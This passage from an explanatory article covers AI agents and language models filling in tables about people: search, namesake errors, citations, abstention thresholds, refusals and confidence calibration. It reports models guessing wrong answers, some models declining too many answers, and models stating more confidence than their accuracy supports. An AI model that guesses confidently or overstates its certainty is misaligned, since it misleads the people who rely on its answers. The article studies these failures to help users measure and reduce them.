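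The agents that searched most did not score highest. Qwen3.6 made 66 tool calls per table, twice as many as GPT-5.5, and had one of the lowest scores. But this comparison is between different models, and a weak model may search more because it is stuck. In OpenRouter's results, which hold the model fixed, raising the search limit from one turn to 25 improved GPT-5.6 Sol's item F1 from 79.8 to 84.0 and its share of perfect tables from 13% to 21%. Changing the search engine had an effect of similar size. The same model with the same limit scored only 77.4 with another engine, so a user who gets poor results has reason to try a different search engine as well as a different model.

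### How cell errors add up

High accuracy per cell can still leave many rows with an error. If each cell is right with probability p and errors are independent, a row of n cells is fully right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per cell | Row of 5 cells fully right | Table of 100 cells fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

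Even if each cell had a 99.9% chance of being correct, a table with five attributes for each of 1,000 people would be completely correct less than 1% of the time. Row accuracy matters more than whether the whole table is correct, especially to a user who combines columns, for example to count the lawyers in one party who went to a certain university.

Real errors aren't independent, which changes how many rows are fully correct. At 95% accuracy per cell, a row of five cells has 0.25 errors on average. The share of fully correct rows could then range from 75%, if no two errors fell in the same row, to 95%, if every row with an error had all five cells wrong. Assuming independence gives 77%, which is close to the lower limit, so real tables will usually have more fully correct rows than that, and the remaining rows will have several wrong cells each.

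Ko-WideSearch shows this clustering. GPT-5.5 got about 74% of cells right in the rows it found, and 19% of its tables were completely right. If its errors were independent, it would get only 9% of eight-cell tables completely right, and those are about the smallest in the benchmark, where the average table has 64 cells. On OpenRouter's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 got almost as many tables completely right as GPT-5.6 Sol (20.2% against 21.0%) even though its item F1 was 16 points lower, so it must have done much worse on the other tables.

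Errors cluster in a table of people partly because some people are much harder to research than others. For example, if an agent got 99% of cells right for 900 people and 59% for the other 100, its overall accuracy would be 95%. It would get 86% of five-cell rows fully right, compared with 77% if it were 95% accurate for every person. Mistaking a person for a namesake clusters errors even more, because it can make the whole row wrong.

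A single mistake can also make a whole column wrong. *SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on specialised websites, such as official statistics and scholarly archives, where the answer appears only after the visitor sets the right filters. In 37.2% of the 156 failed attempts examined, the agent ended up in the wrong set of records, and in 27.6% it applied the wrong criterion. Only 10.3% failed because the agent put the final answer together badly. Agents often reached a relevant website but read it under the wrong settings. If an agent uses a parliament's database to look up 200 politicians and selects the wrong term, it could list many of them in posts they no longer hold.

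### Gathering evidence before coding it

Zhu and colleagues designed their four-step system for political biographies to keep finding evidence separate from turning it into data.

1. The agent starts with a name and an approximate role, and runs a broad search.
2. It reads the results, adds what it has verified to a running report and uses each discovery to choose the next search. Once it learns that Erik Solheim led the UN Environment Programme, for example, it can look for posts connected with that job.
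3. Between steps it keeps only the task, its recent actions and the report in its prompt, so that old web pages don't crowd out the useful facts.
4. When the report is finished, a separate model call reads only the report and extracts each post, with its organisation, role and dates.

The agent typically makes 15 to 25 searches and reads 12 to 20 documents per person. The whole process costs about $0.21 per person.

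Zhu and colleagues tested the extraction step first. They gave several models the online encyclopedia pages of 197 Chinese officials and compared the results with a database that trained research assistants had compiled mainly from the same pages. The best model's F1 was 11 points higher than the assistants', and the leading models found 10 to 16 percentage points more of the true career events than the assistants did. The models may have had an advantage if the pages had grown since the assistants read them. Even so, extracting data from a good biography no longer looks like the hard part. The models cost about $0.13 per official, compared with an estimated $6.25 for a human coder.

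The search test covered 398 politicians from the United States and elsewhere, including governors, members of Congress and ministers from 36 countries. The baseline was a model that read only each person's Wikipedia page.

| Change from reading Wikipedia alone, in percentage points | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the full web | +14.7 | +31.4 | −5.2 |
| Agent with Wikipedia blocked | +11.7 | +24.3 | −4.1 |

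The agent found far more facts, but a slightly larger share of them were wrong. Its precision was 82% to 85%, so roughly one recorded fact in six failed the check. Zhu and colleagues consider this acceptable for most research because the extra facts outweigh the extra errors. The agent is less suitable for someone who will publish a claim about each person.

The recall figures are probably too high in absolute terms, because the answer key omits any fact that every method missed. The researchers built the key by pooling every claim the competing methods produced and having a model check each one against the sources. Human reviewers agreed with over 90% of the model's judgements in the samples they checked.

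The full-web agent raised F1 by 15.1 points for the Americans and 14.3 for everyone else. These gains don't support Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that search helps most where Wikipedia coverage is thin. All of these people held high office, so the study provides little evidence about delegates or alumni.

In the last experiment, the researchers gave the extraction model the same set of retrieved pages in two forms. The full text, at about 300,000 tokens, raised F1 by 4.5 points over Wikipedia alone. Selected passages from those pages, at about 30,000 tokens, raised it by 10.4 points and caused a smaller loss of precision. A model that receives every page in full can overlook facts that are in the prompt. Someone building a simpler system can copy this step by having the model extract the relevant passages about each person before it fills any cells.

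### People missing from Wikidata

In *Lost and Found*, Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) studied little-known people named in nineteenth-century British music periodicals, such as the "Miss Orton" who sang a solo part in a concert that *The Musical Times* covered in 1876. For 113 people with no Wikidata entry, annotators searched the periodicals and the web by hand for six attributes. The table compares what they found with what Wikidata holds about 492 people from the same periodicals who have entries.

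| Attribute | In Wikidata: value available | Not in Wikidata: value found by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 98.6% | 93.8% |
| Gender | 99.8% | 90.2% |
| Family name | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Country of citizenship | 84.6% | 77.7% |
| Given name | 98.4% | 50.9% |
| Date of birth | 97.4% | 15.2% |

The researchers then had six models answer the same questions, both from memory and with three passages from the periodicals. The models were highly accurate on gender and family name, fairly good on occupation and citizenship, and poor on date of birth. The easy attributes needed almost no research, since "Miss Orton" includes a surname and a title that indicates gender, and a person described in a concert review as singing a solo is probably a singer.

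These were mostly mid-sized, older models, and they searched a collection of periodicals instead of the web, so a current agent could do better. But it can't find a date that nobody has published, and the annotators found a reliable date of birth for only 17 of the 113 people. If an agent returned dates for 80 of them, most of those dates could be guesses or belong to other people with the same name.

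The reference answers are based on little evidence. The entry for the soprano Agnes Larkcom uses one line in *The Musical Times* that lists her among several commended students, and a page from a singing teacher's website. For someone this obscure, a single mistaken page can lead both the agent and the person checking it to the same wrong answer.

### When the namesake has more pages

Search can reduce confabulation, but it can also lead a model to conflate people who share a name. If a little-known person shares a name with a well-documented one, most search results will be about the namesake, and if nobody has written about the person on the list, all of them will be about other people. Suppose 98 of the 100 pages that mention a name are about someone famous and the other two are about the person on the list. An agent that opens five pages at random has a 90% chance of missing both. Search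 engines tend to rank popular pages higher, which makes the odds worse.

The agent's next searches can then reinforce the mistake. An agent like Zhu and colleagues' uses each discovery to choose the next query, even when it has found the wrong person. Once it has read that Anna Weber is a lawyer in Vienna, it may search for her law firm, and the results will confirm what it has found. The row ends up complete and consistent, with a real source for every value, but it describes the lawyer instead of the intended person. A reviewer would catch an invented university sooner, because no page would support it.

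A model can also mix up the values of entries with similar names. In a run that OpenRouter published, the agent had to list clinics near Fresno, California. It listed the same Saturday hours for two Planned Parenthood clinics, although only one was open on Saturdays.

The best protection against confusing people who share a name is to include identifying details in the query and have the agent record which ones a page matches before it copies any value. A page that matches only the name should count as a possible match. Withholding one known detail from the prompt remains a useful check, because the right person's page will often contain it.

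Here is how search might change the results for the invented list of 1,000 people.

| Invented list | Correct, closed-book | Correct, with search | Wrong, closed-book | Wrong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 190 | 196 | 8 | 3 |
| Moderately documented | 210 | 272 | 70 | 20 |
| Little known | 170 | 300 | 202 | 105 |
| Everyone | 570 | 768 | 280 | 128 |

Suppose 40 of the 280 errors the model made without search were facts about a namesake, compared with 80 of the 128 errors it made with search. Search would then have cut total errors by more than half but doubled the number of namesake errors. Most of the remaining errors would come with a real web page that appears to support them.

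### What a citation for each cell proves

An agent can attach a source to every value, but a list of the pages it opened is weak evidence because many of them may have contributed nothing. SearchOS accepts a value only if it can assign the value to a particular row and column and find the supporting words on the page. It stores the web address and the excerpt with the cell. If two sources disagree, it marks a conflict instead of overwriting one value with the other. The scores Zhang and colleagues report cover the values, but not how often the excerpts support them.

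Even a perfect excerpt settles only some of what a user needs to know.

| Question | What the citation shows | How to check the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Is the value on the page? | Yes, if the excerpt is an exact copy | A program can search the page for the excerpt |
| Does it answer the right question? | Only if the excerpt includes the whole statement, such as "graduated from Leeds" | Read the sentence, since "Leeds" alone could be an employer |
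| Is the page about the right person? | No | Compare the page with the identifying details on the list |
| Is the value still true? | No | Look for the page's date and for newer sources |
| Is the page itself right? | No | Find a second source that didn't copy the first |

It is hard to check whether sources are independent, because many websites copy biographies from Wikipedia or from one another, so five citations can all go back to one mistake. A birth year found in both a civil register and an employer's website is better supported than one found in ten identical biographies.

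Citations are least useful for "none" answers, because web pages rarely mention that someone has no degree. An agent can list its failed searches, but they don't prove that the person has no degree.

The main benefit of citations is faster checking. A reviewer with the address and the excerpt can confirm a value in seconds instead of repeating the search. Web pages change and disappear, though, so the user should also save a copy of each page, as Zhu and colleagues' system does. Without one, a reviewer who opens the link a year later can't tell whether the agent misread the page or somebody has edited it since.

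## Deciding when the model should leave an answer blank

Even with web search, the user will often have to choose between a doubtful answer and a blank. The better choice depends on how likely the answer is to be correct and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and a blank earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of

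p − L(1 − p).

This is better than a blank only if p is greater than a threshold t:

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues point out that giving t points for a blank and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. If a blank earns 75% credit, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

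To choose L, the user can ask how many correct answers they would give up to avoid one wrong answer. L might be 1 for a rough count of graduates per university and 50 for a published claim that someone is a lobbyist. An L of 50 makes the threshold 98%.

One kind of mistake in a yes/no column can be worse than the other. Suppose wrongly calling someone a lobbyist is nine times as bad as wrongly saying they aren't one. The model should then answer "yes" if the probability that the person is a lobbyist is above 90%, "no" if it is below 50%, and leave the cell blank in between. Record linkage also uses two cutoffs with an undecided zone between them.

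A blank can also be worth something, because a researcher can see which answers to look up. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and a blank earns b points, the threshold for answering rises to (L + b)/(1 + L). For example, suppose a researcher will fill every blank correctly, and the effort of filling each one cancels 0.4 points of its value. Then b is 0.6, and with L = 3 the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

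### The invented list with a penalty of 3

Here are the closed-book results for the invented list of 1,000 people, split by fame as before. The last column gives the penalty at which each group's score would be zero.

| Invented list | Correct | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 190 | 8 | 182 | 166 | 23.8 |
| Moderately documented | 210 | 70 | 140 | 0 | 3.0 |
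| Little known | 170 | 202 | −32 | −436 | 0.8 |
| Everyone | 570 | 280 | 290 | −270 | 2.0 |

With a penalty of 3, the table scores −270. An empty table would score 0, so this user would be better off without the model's answers. Deleting every answer about a little-known person raises the score to 166 but cuts coverage from 85% to 48%.

Deleting a whole group is crude because the rule applies to each cell. The moderately documented group has 280 answers, of which 75% are correct, so it scores 210 − 3 × 70 = 0. Suppose half of those answers each had a 95% chance of being right and the other half a 55% chance. The first half would score 133 − 3 × 7 = 112 and the second half 77 − 3 × 63 = −112. Keeping only the first half would gain 112 points, but the user would need a way to tell the two halves apart.

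"None" answers have to meet the same threshold. The model gave 50 of them and only 30 (60%) were correct, so they score 30 − 3 × 20 = −30. This user should treat each one as unknown unless other evidence supports it.

### Why models guess

A benchmark that counts only correct answers sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero, so any guess is better than a blank. Kalai and colleagues prove that on every test that marks answers right or wrong and gives blanks no credit, leaving a blank is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

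They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a model grades replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

Developers use accuracy scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, so a method that replaces wrong guesses with blanks can seem to make a model worse. On SimpleQA, for example, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but if each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

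### Telling the model what an error costs

The simplest way to get blanks is to ask for them, but this doesn't always work. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, describes asking an open model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. This is a single anecdote about a model that is now old, but the instruction has a general weakness because it doesn't define how sure the model must be before it answers.

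Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an open rubric. For a table, the prompt could offer 1 point for a correct value, deduct 3 for a wrong one and give 0 for "unknown", so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

They tested this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four models that were then at or near the frontier. The prompts stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The researchers also tried a consistency check:

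1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it answers "I don't know".

When the prompt set the threshold at zero, leaving an answer blank had no value, so the model picked the better of its two answers. The table shows the average score per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

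| | Penalty not stated, one answer | Penalty not stated, with check | Penalty stated, one answer | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and adding the check helped further. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the penalty worked about as well as the check, and it takes much less compute because it needs no extra answers.

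When the prompt didn't state the penalty, the check lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5 went from 49% right and 44% wrong to 42% right and 14% wrong. It would score seven points lower on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, but most people filling in a table would accept 7 fewer correct answers per 100 to avoid 30 wrong ones.

The results at higher penalties are less encouraging. Kalai and colleagues report that, with one exception, models left more blanks as the stated threshold rose, but they still left far too few. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering nothing. At a penalty of 3, the prompt told each model to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right, yet fewer than 75% of its answers were right.

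A user can therefore state a penalty but shouldn't assume that the model will apply it accurately. Stating a higher penalty than the real one may help. The user could test several on people whose details are already known, then keep the one that gives the best score under the real penalty.

### When wrong answers agree

The consistency check works because a guessing model often gives different guesses. If it gives each possible value i with probability qᵢ, two independent answers agree with probability

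q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …

Two random guesses at a birthday match 1 time in 365, so checking whether two answers agree removes nearly every guess. Two guesses among five equally likely universities match 20% of the time. But if a model that knows nothing about someone answers with the main party 85% of the time and another party 15% of the time, its two answers match 74.5% of the time. Requiring three matching answers lowers this only to about 62%. The check is therefore weakest for attributes such as party and gender, where a model can guess from base rates or from the name.

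The check also misses errors that the model makes every time. If the model confuses a little-known person with a famous namesake, it may give the namesake's birth year in both answers. In the experiment without stated penalties, the check missed about a third of GPT-5's errors and about two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's.

In a table, the two answers should come from separate prompts, because a model that can see its first answer may repeat it. The check takes two answers and a comparison for each cell, although a program can compare dates and other values with a fixed format. A user with a limited budget could skip the check for well-known people, because the model's answers about them are nearly all correct.

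### Training a model or a separate filter

Developers can also train a model to leave blanks, or train a second system to decide which answers to keep. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

The first approach trained the model to answer questions or write "IDK", rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones. Twelve training runs produced no consistent improvement. Each used only 504 questions and a single machine, so the results are weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve.

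In the second approach, the original model still wrote the answers, and the researchers trained a separate version of it to judge them. They trained this selector on 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions, with each answer marked right or wrong. The system released an answer only if the selector's estimate of the chance that the answer was right exceeded the threshold. For comparison, the researchers built a simpler filter from the original model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, adjusted on 500 questions with known answers.

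| New questions from the same trivia collection, thresholds of 65% and 85% combined | Simple filter | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers | 23.0% | 14.5% |

Per 100 questions, the selector released about 26 correct answers and the simple filter 16, while both released four or five wrong ones. On a second collection of questions, the selector still beat the simple filter but scored worse than leaving every answer blank. A filter that works on trivia may therefore fail on a list of delegates. Anyone training one should use hand-checked cells from the same list, or a very similar one, and test it on other cells.

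### Accuracy and hallucination rate

Some models leave far more blanks than others under the same instructions, so the choice of model matters too. The most widely reported comparison is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The models cannot use search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

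Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of abstentions. The benchmark's main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The net score uses a penalty of 1, so it rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. This differs from the share of its answers that are wrong, because the hallucination rate excludes correct answers.

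A model can therefore have the highest accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2%, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions. It failed to answer 32.8% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 72.6% of those, or 23.8% of all questions. Wrong answers made up about 26% of its right and wrong answers combined. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had lower accuracy (65.4%) and a lower hallucination rate (63.6%), and their net scores were level.

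The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. In the invented list, it is 80% for the well-known people and 61% for the little-known people. The rate for the well-known people is high because the model gave a wrong answer for 8 of the 10 it didn't get right. Yet only 4% of the answers about well-known people are wrong, compared with 54% of those about little-known people.

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of *AA-Omniscience* in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. On the leaderboard that autumn, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

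These figures are enough to work out roughly how two of the models would score under other penalties.

| Per 100 questions, calculated before rounding | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who will check every answer and wants as many correct ones as possible. Gemini 4 Carbon is better when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

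This ranking may not hold for a list of people, because the benchmark covers 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software rather than focusing on people. One question, for example, is about the heating value of coal coke. The question writers also removed ambiguity, so the benchmark can't show whether a model leaves a blank when several people share a name.

In the overall model index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October, accuracy on this benchmark still counts for more than avoiding hallucinations (10% of the total against 5%).

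### When a model leaves too many blanks

How readily a model leaves an answer blank depends only partly on how much it has learned. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in a test closer to a table of people. They drew random subjects, including people, from Wikidata and asked 25 models for a short overview of each with three specific facts. One prompt asked for Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. Prompts about people included their years of birth and death to distinguish them from namesakes.

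Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described the right subject in 38.8% of their replies. Gemma declined to answer in only 2.5% of replies and gave a wrong description in 58.7%. Llama declined in 31.2% and gave a wrong description in 30.0%, about half Gemma's rate.

Other models declined much more often, including GPT-5-mini (49.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (49.4%), and Robertson and colleagues argue that such caution can make a model much less useful. But a high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is too cautious, since it may not know the answers. GPT-4.1-mini declined almost nothing, and about 78% of its replies described the right subject while 22% didn't. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 46% and 4%. If the two models know about the same amount, GPT-5-mini gave up 32 good replies per 100 questions to avoid 18 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad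 reply is more than about 1.8 times the benefit of a good one.

The same model's caution looks much more sensible on SimpleQA. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the answers it added were right, so leaving those questions blank was justified at almost any penalty for errors.

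A user can run the same test on a table by sampling the blank cells, asking the model for its best guess at each one, and checking the guesses by hand. If the share of correct guesses exceeds t, the model is leaving too many blanks. Suppose the model guessed correctly for 36 of the 150 blanks in the invented list. That is 24%, far below the 75% threshold, so the user should leave those cells blank.

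The test also shows when a score rewards a model for answering nothing. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored zero on their benchmark, placing it fourth of 36 models in 2025. Anyone who reports a penalised score should therefore report coverage with it.

### Refusals

Sometimes a model declines to answer for reasons unrelated to how likely it is to be right. It may refuse a question about a private person's religion or home address on privacy grounds, or a filter may block the name entirely, as happened with the journalist Martin Bernklau, so changing the stated penalty for wrong answers won't necessarily prevent these refusals.

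The best-documented recent refusals concern safety rather than privacy. When its safety system flags a question, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can pass it to an older Claude model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in June that this happened in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on scientific questions, including some in AA-Omniscience. The published scores therefore partly reflect the older model's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

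These cases don't show how often models refuse to answer questions about private people, but Vals AI's approach also suits a table. If the user sends refused cells to a second model, the table should record which model answered, and the user should calculate the scores with and without those cells.

Privacy refusals can also bias a table. If a model gives the party of well-known politicians but not of private citizens, the completed cells will overrepresent politicians. Before rewording a prompt to get around a refusal, the user should consider whether the table ought to contain the fact. The EU's data protection law gives extra protection to data on people's political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation.

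### Recording why a cell has no value

Neither AA-Omniscience nor KGHaluBench separates all the reasons for a missing answer. AA-Omniscience counts a model that asks for more context as not having attempted the question, just like one that says it doesn't know. KGHaluBench groups refusals with admissions of ignorance. Combining these cases is reasonable when comparing models, but someone filling in a table needs to know why an answer is missing, because the reason determines what to do next.

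The prompt can require one of four codes whenever the model gives no value. The counts below break down the 150 blanks and 50 "none" answers in the invented list.

| Code | Meaning | Invented list | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNKNOWN | The model has identified the person but lacks the fact | 85 | Look for a document about the person |
| AMBIGUOUS | More than one person fits the entry | 45 | Add an identifying detail and ask again |
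| REFUSED | The model declines to give the fact | 20 | Decide whether the table should contain it |
| NONE | The model claims that no value exists | 50 | Check it like any other answer |

An empty cell should never be a valid reply. The program can then treat it as a skipped row and ask again.

The difference between UNKNOWN and AMBIGUOUS matters because a committed answer can fail in two ways. Ignoring the small chance that a namesake has the same value,

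P(correct) = P(right person) × P(correct value, given the right person).

If the model is 80% likely to have the right person and 90% likely to know that person's university, its answer has a 72% chance of being correct. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, it should leave the cell blank. Adding an employer or birth year that identifies the person would raise the chance to 90%, and the model could then answer even though it had learned nothing new about where the person studied. An ambiguous name also affects every cell in the row, while UNKNOWN may apply to only one.

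OpenAI says that, under its guidelines, it is better for a model to ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. A model can ask during a conversation, but nobody is there to reply when it is filling in a thousand rows. The AMBIGUOUS code lets the user collect those questions and answer them together.

The model generates the codes itself, and they can give the wrong reason for a missing value. A model may choose AMBIGUOUS for someone who never appeared in its training data, just because the name is common. To check, the user can add a detail that rules out the namesakes and ask again. If the model still can't answer, it probably lacks the fact.

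## Checking whether stated confidence can be trusted

A rule such as "answer only if the chance of being right is above 75%" requires an estimate of that chance for every cell. Models readily provide one, but if a model gives 90% confidence for each of 100 universities, the user still has to check whether about 90 of them are right.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A user can get the figure in four ways.

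- **The model's own words.** The prompt asks for a number from 0 to 100 beside each answer. This works with any model and costs almost nothing.
- **Token probabilities.** A model gives each token a probability as it writes. Multiplying them would penalise long answers, so Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Fill*, take the geometric mean, (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n), for an answer of n tokens. In a variant called P(True), the model reads its own answer and judges whether it is true, and the confidence is the probability of the word "True".
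- **Agreement among repeated answers.** The user asks the same question ten times, say, and takes the share of replies that give the most common value.
- **A separately trained predictor.** The selector that Terven and colleagues trained is an example.

Many providers don't reveal token probabilities, and these probabilities mean little for models that reason at length before answering. Liu and colleagues found that the probability of the final answer in these models was almost always close to 1, because the model had already reached the answer in its reasoning.

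### Comparing confidence with results

A reliability table groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. If the two match in every group, the model is calibrated. The table below covers the 850 committed answers in the invented list of 1,000 people and assumes, for simplicity, that the model used only three confidence figures.

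| Invented list: stated confidence | Answers | Predicted correct | Actually correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 336 | 84% |
| 75% | 300 | 225 | 180 | 60% |
| 50% | 150 | 75 | 54 | 36% |
| All (average 80%) | 850 | 680 | 570 | 67% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

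ECE = (400 × 0.11 + 300 × 0.15 + 150 × 0.14) / 850 = 0.13.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)² over individual answers, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 95% confidence, a right answer scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025. The invented list scores 0.206. Stating 67%, the overall accuracy, for every answer would score 0.221, so the model's stated confidence is only slightly better than a constant.

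*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that ECE depends on how the scorer groups answers. A wide group can hide overconfidence in one half and underconfidence in the other. The Brier score avoids this problem, and a model gets its best expected score only by reporting its actual confidence. But it also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, so a better score doesn't prove better calibration. Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, which makes scores from different lists hard to compare.

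The most useful consequence of calibration for someone with a list is that the confidences add up to the expected number of correct answers. The invented model has an average confidence of 0.80 over 850 answers, so it should get 680 right, but it gets only 570. If the stated confidences were accurate and errors were independent, the count would usually fall within about 20 of 680, so chance doesn't explain a shortfall of 110. Clustered errors would widen that range but wouldn't change the expected total.

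### Ranking answers

A model can be badly calibrated and still give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The invented list has an AUROC of 0.71. Halving every confidence figure would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC the same. Writing "67%" beside every answer would give perfect overall calibration but an AUROC of 0.5.

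*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measured both properties on PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure.

| Source of confidence | ECE, chat models | AUROC, chat models | ECE, reasoning models | AUROC, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own words | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Token probabilities | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| P(True) | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
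| Trained predictor of whether the model knows the answer | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Score from the model's attention patterns | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

The models' stated confidence was the worst calibrated and ranked answers poorly. The attention score had the lowest ECE but ranked answers little better than chance, so choosing a method by ECE alone would be a mistake. Token probabilities were poorly calibrated but ranked answers usefully. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) found the same combination in small programs that pick out names in text, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86 and an ECE of 0.24 to 0.47. It advises using such scores for ranking but not as probabilities.

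A plot of error rate against coverage, the share of answers accepted, shows how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The user accepts the most confident answers first and records the error rate as less confident ones are added.

| Invented list: answers released | Coverage | Wrong, as a share of answers released |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence only | 40% | 16% |
| 75% and above | 70% | 26% |
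| All committed answers | 85% | 33% |

The curve rises steadily, so confidence helps in choosing which answers to keep, whereas a flat curve would mean it was useless for this. The user could halve the error rate by discarding more than half the answers, but could not get it down to 10%. The 400 answers in the most confident group all have the same stated confidence, so the user has no way to pick the best of them.

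### Confidence in missing table cells

Liu and colleagues measured one point on this curve for a task similar to filling in a list. They took 2,200 real tables from eleven sources, hid one cell in each, and had models fill it in. They then calculated the share of all the hidden cells that a user could fill correctly while keeping at least 90% of the released answers right.

| Model | Source of confidence | All eleven sources | Wikipedia tables |
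|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Own words | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | Token probabilities | 54% | 38% |
| o4-mini | Own words | 56% | 13% |
| o4-mini | Agreement among ten answers | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Own words | 38% | 0% |
| o3-pro | Own words | 56% | 43% |
| Auto-Fill (GPT version) | Three recalibrated sources | 66% | 33% |

A score of 0% means that even the model's most confident answers were less than 90% correct, not that every answer was wrong. The researchers treated answers with the same confidence as a single group, so if a model gives its highest confidence to too many wrong answers, none of its answers can be selected. For o4-mini on Wikipedia tables, even the cells with the most agreement among ten answers were less than 90% correct.

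Auto-Fill, the researchers' own system, combines three small models that specialise in recalling facts, reasoning and writing code. It converts each model's confidence score to a common scale and gives the answer with the highest score, or leaves the cell blank if every score is too low. It did best overall, but many of the hidden cells could be worked out from the rest of the table, such as a percentage that brings a row to 100%. Filling in the Wikipedia tables depends more on recalling facts, and there o3-pro and GPT-5.2 with token probabilities did better than Auto-Fill.

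A few confident errors can lower these scores sharply. With the same method, o3-pro scored 64% on one source and 2% on another. The researchers also required an exact match, so a correct value in the wrong format counted as an error.

### Frontier models in 2026

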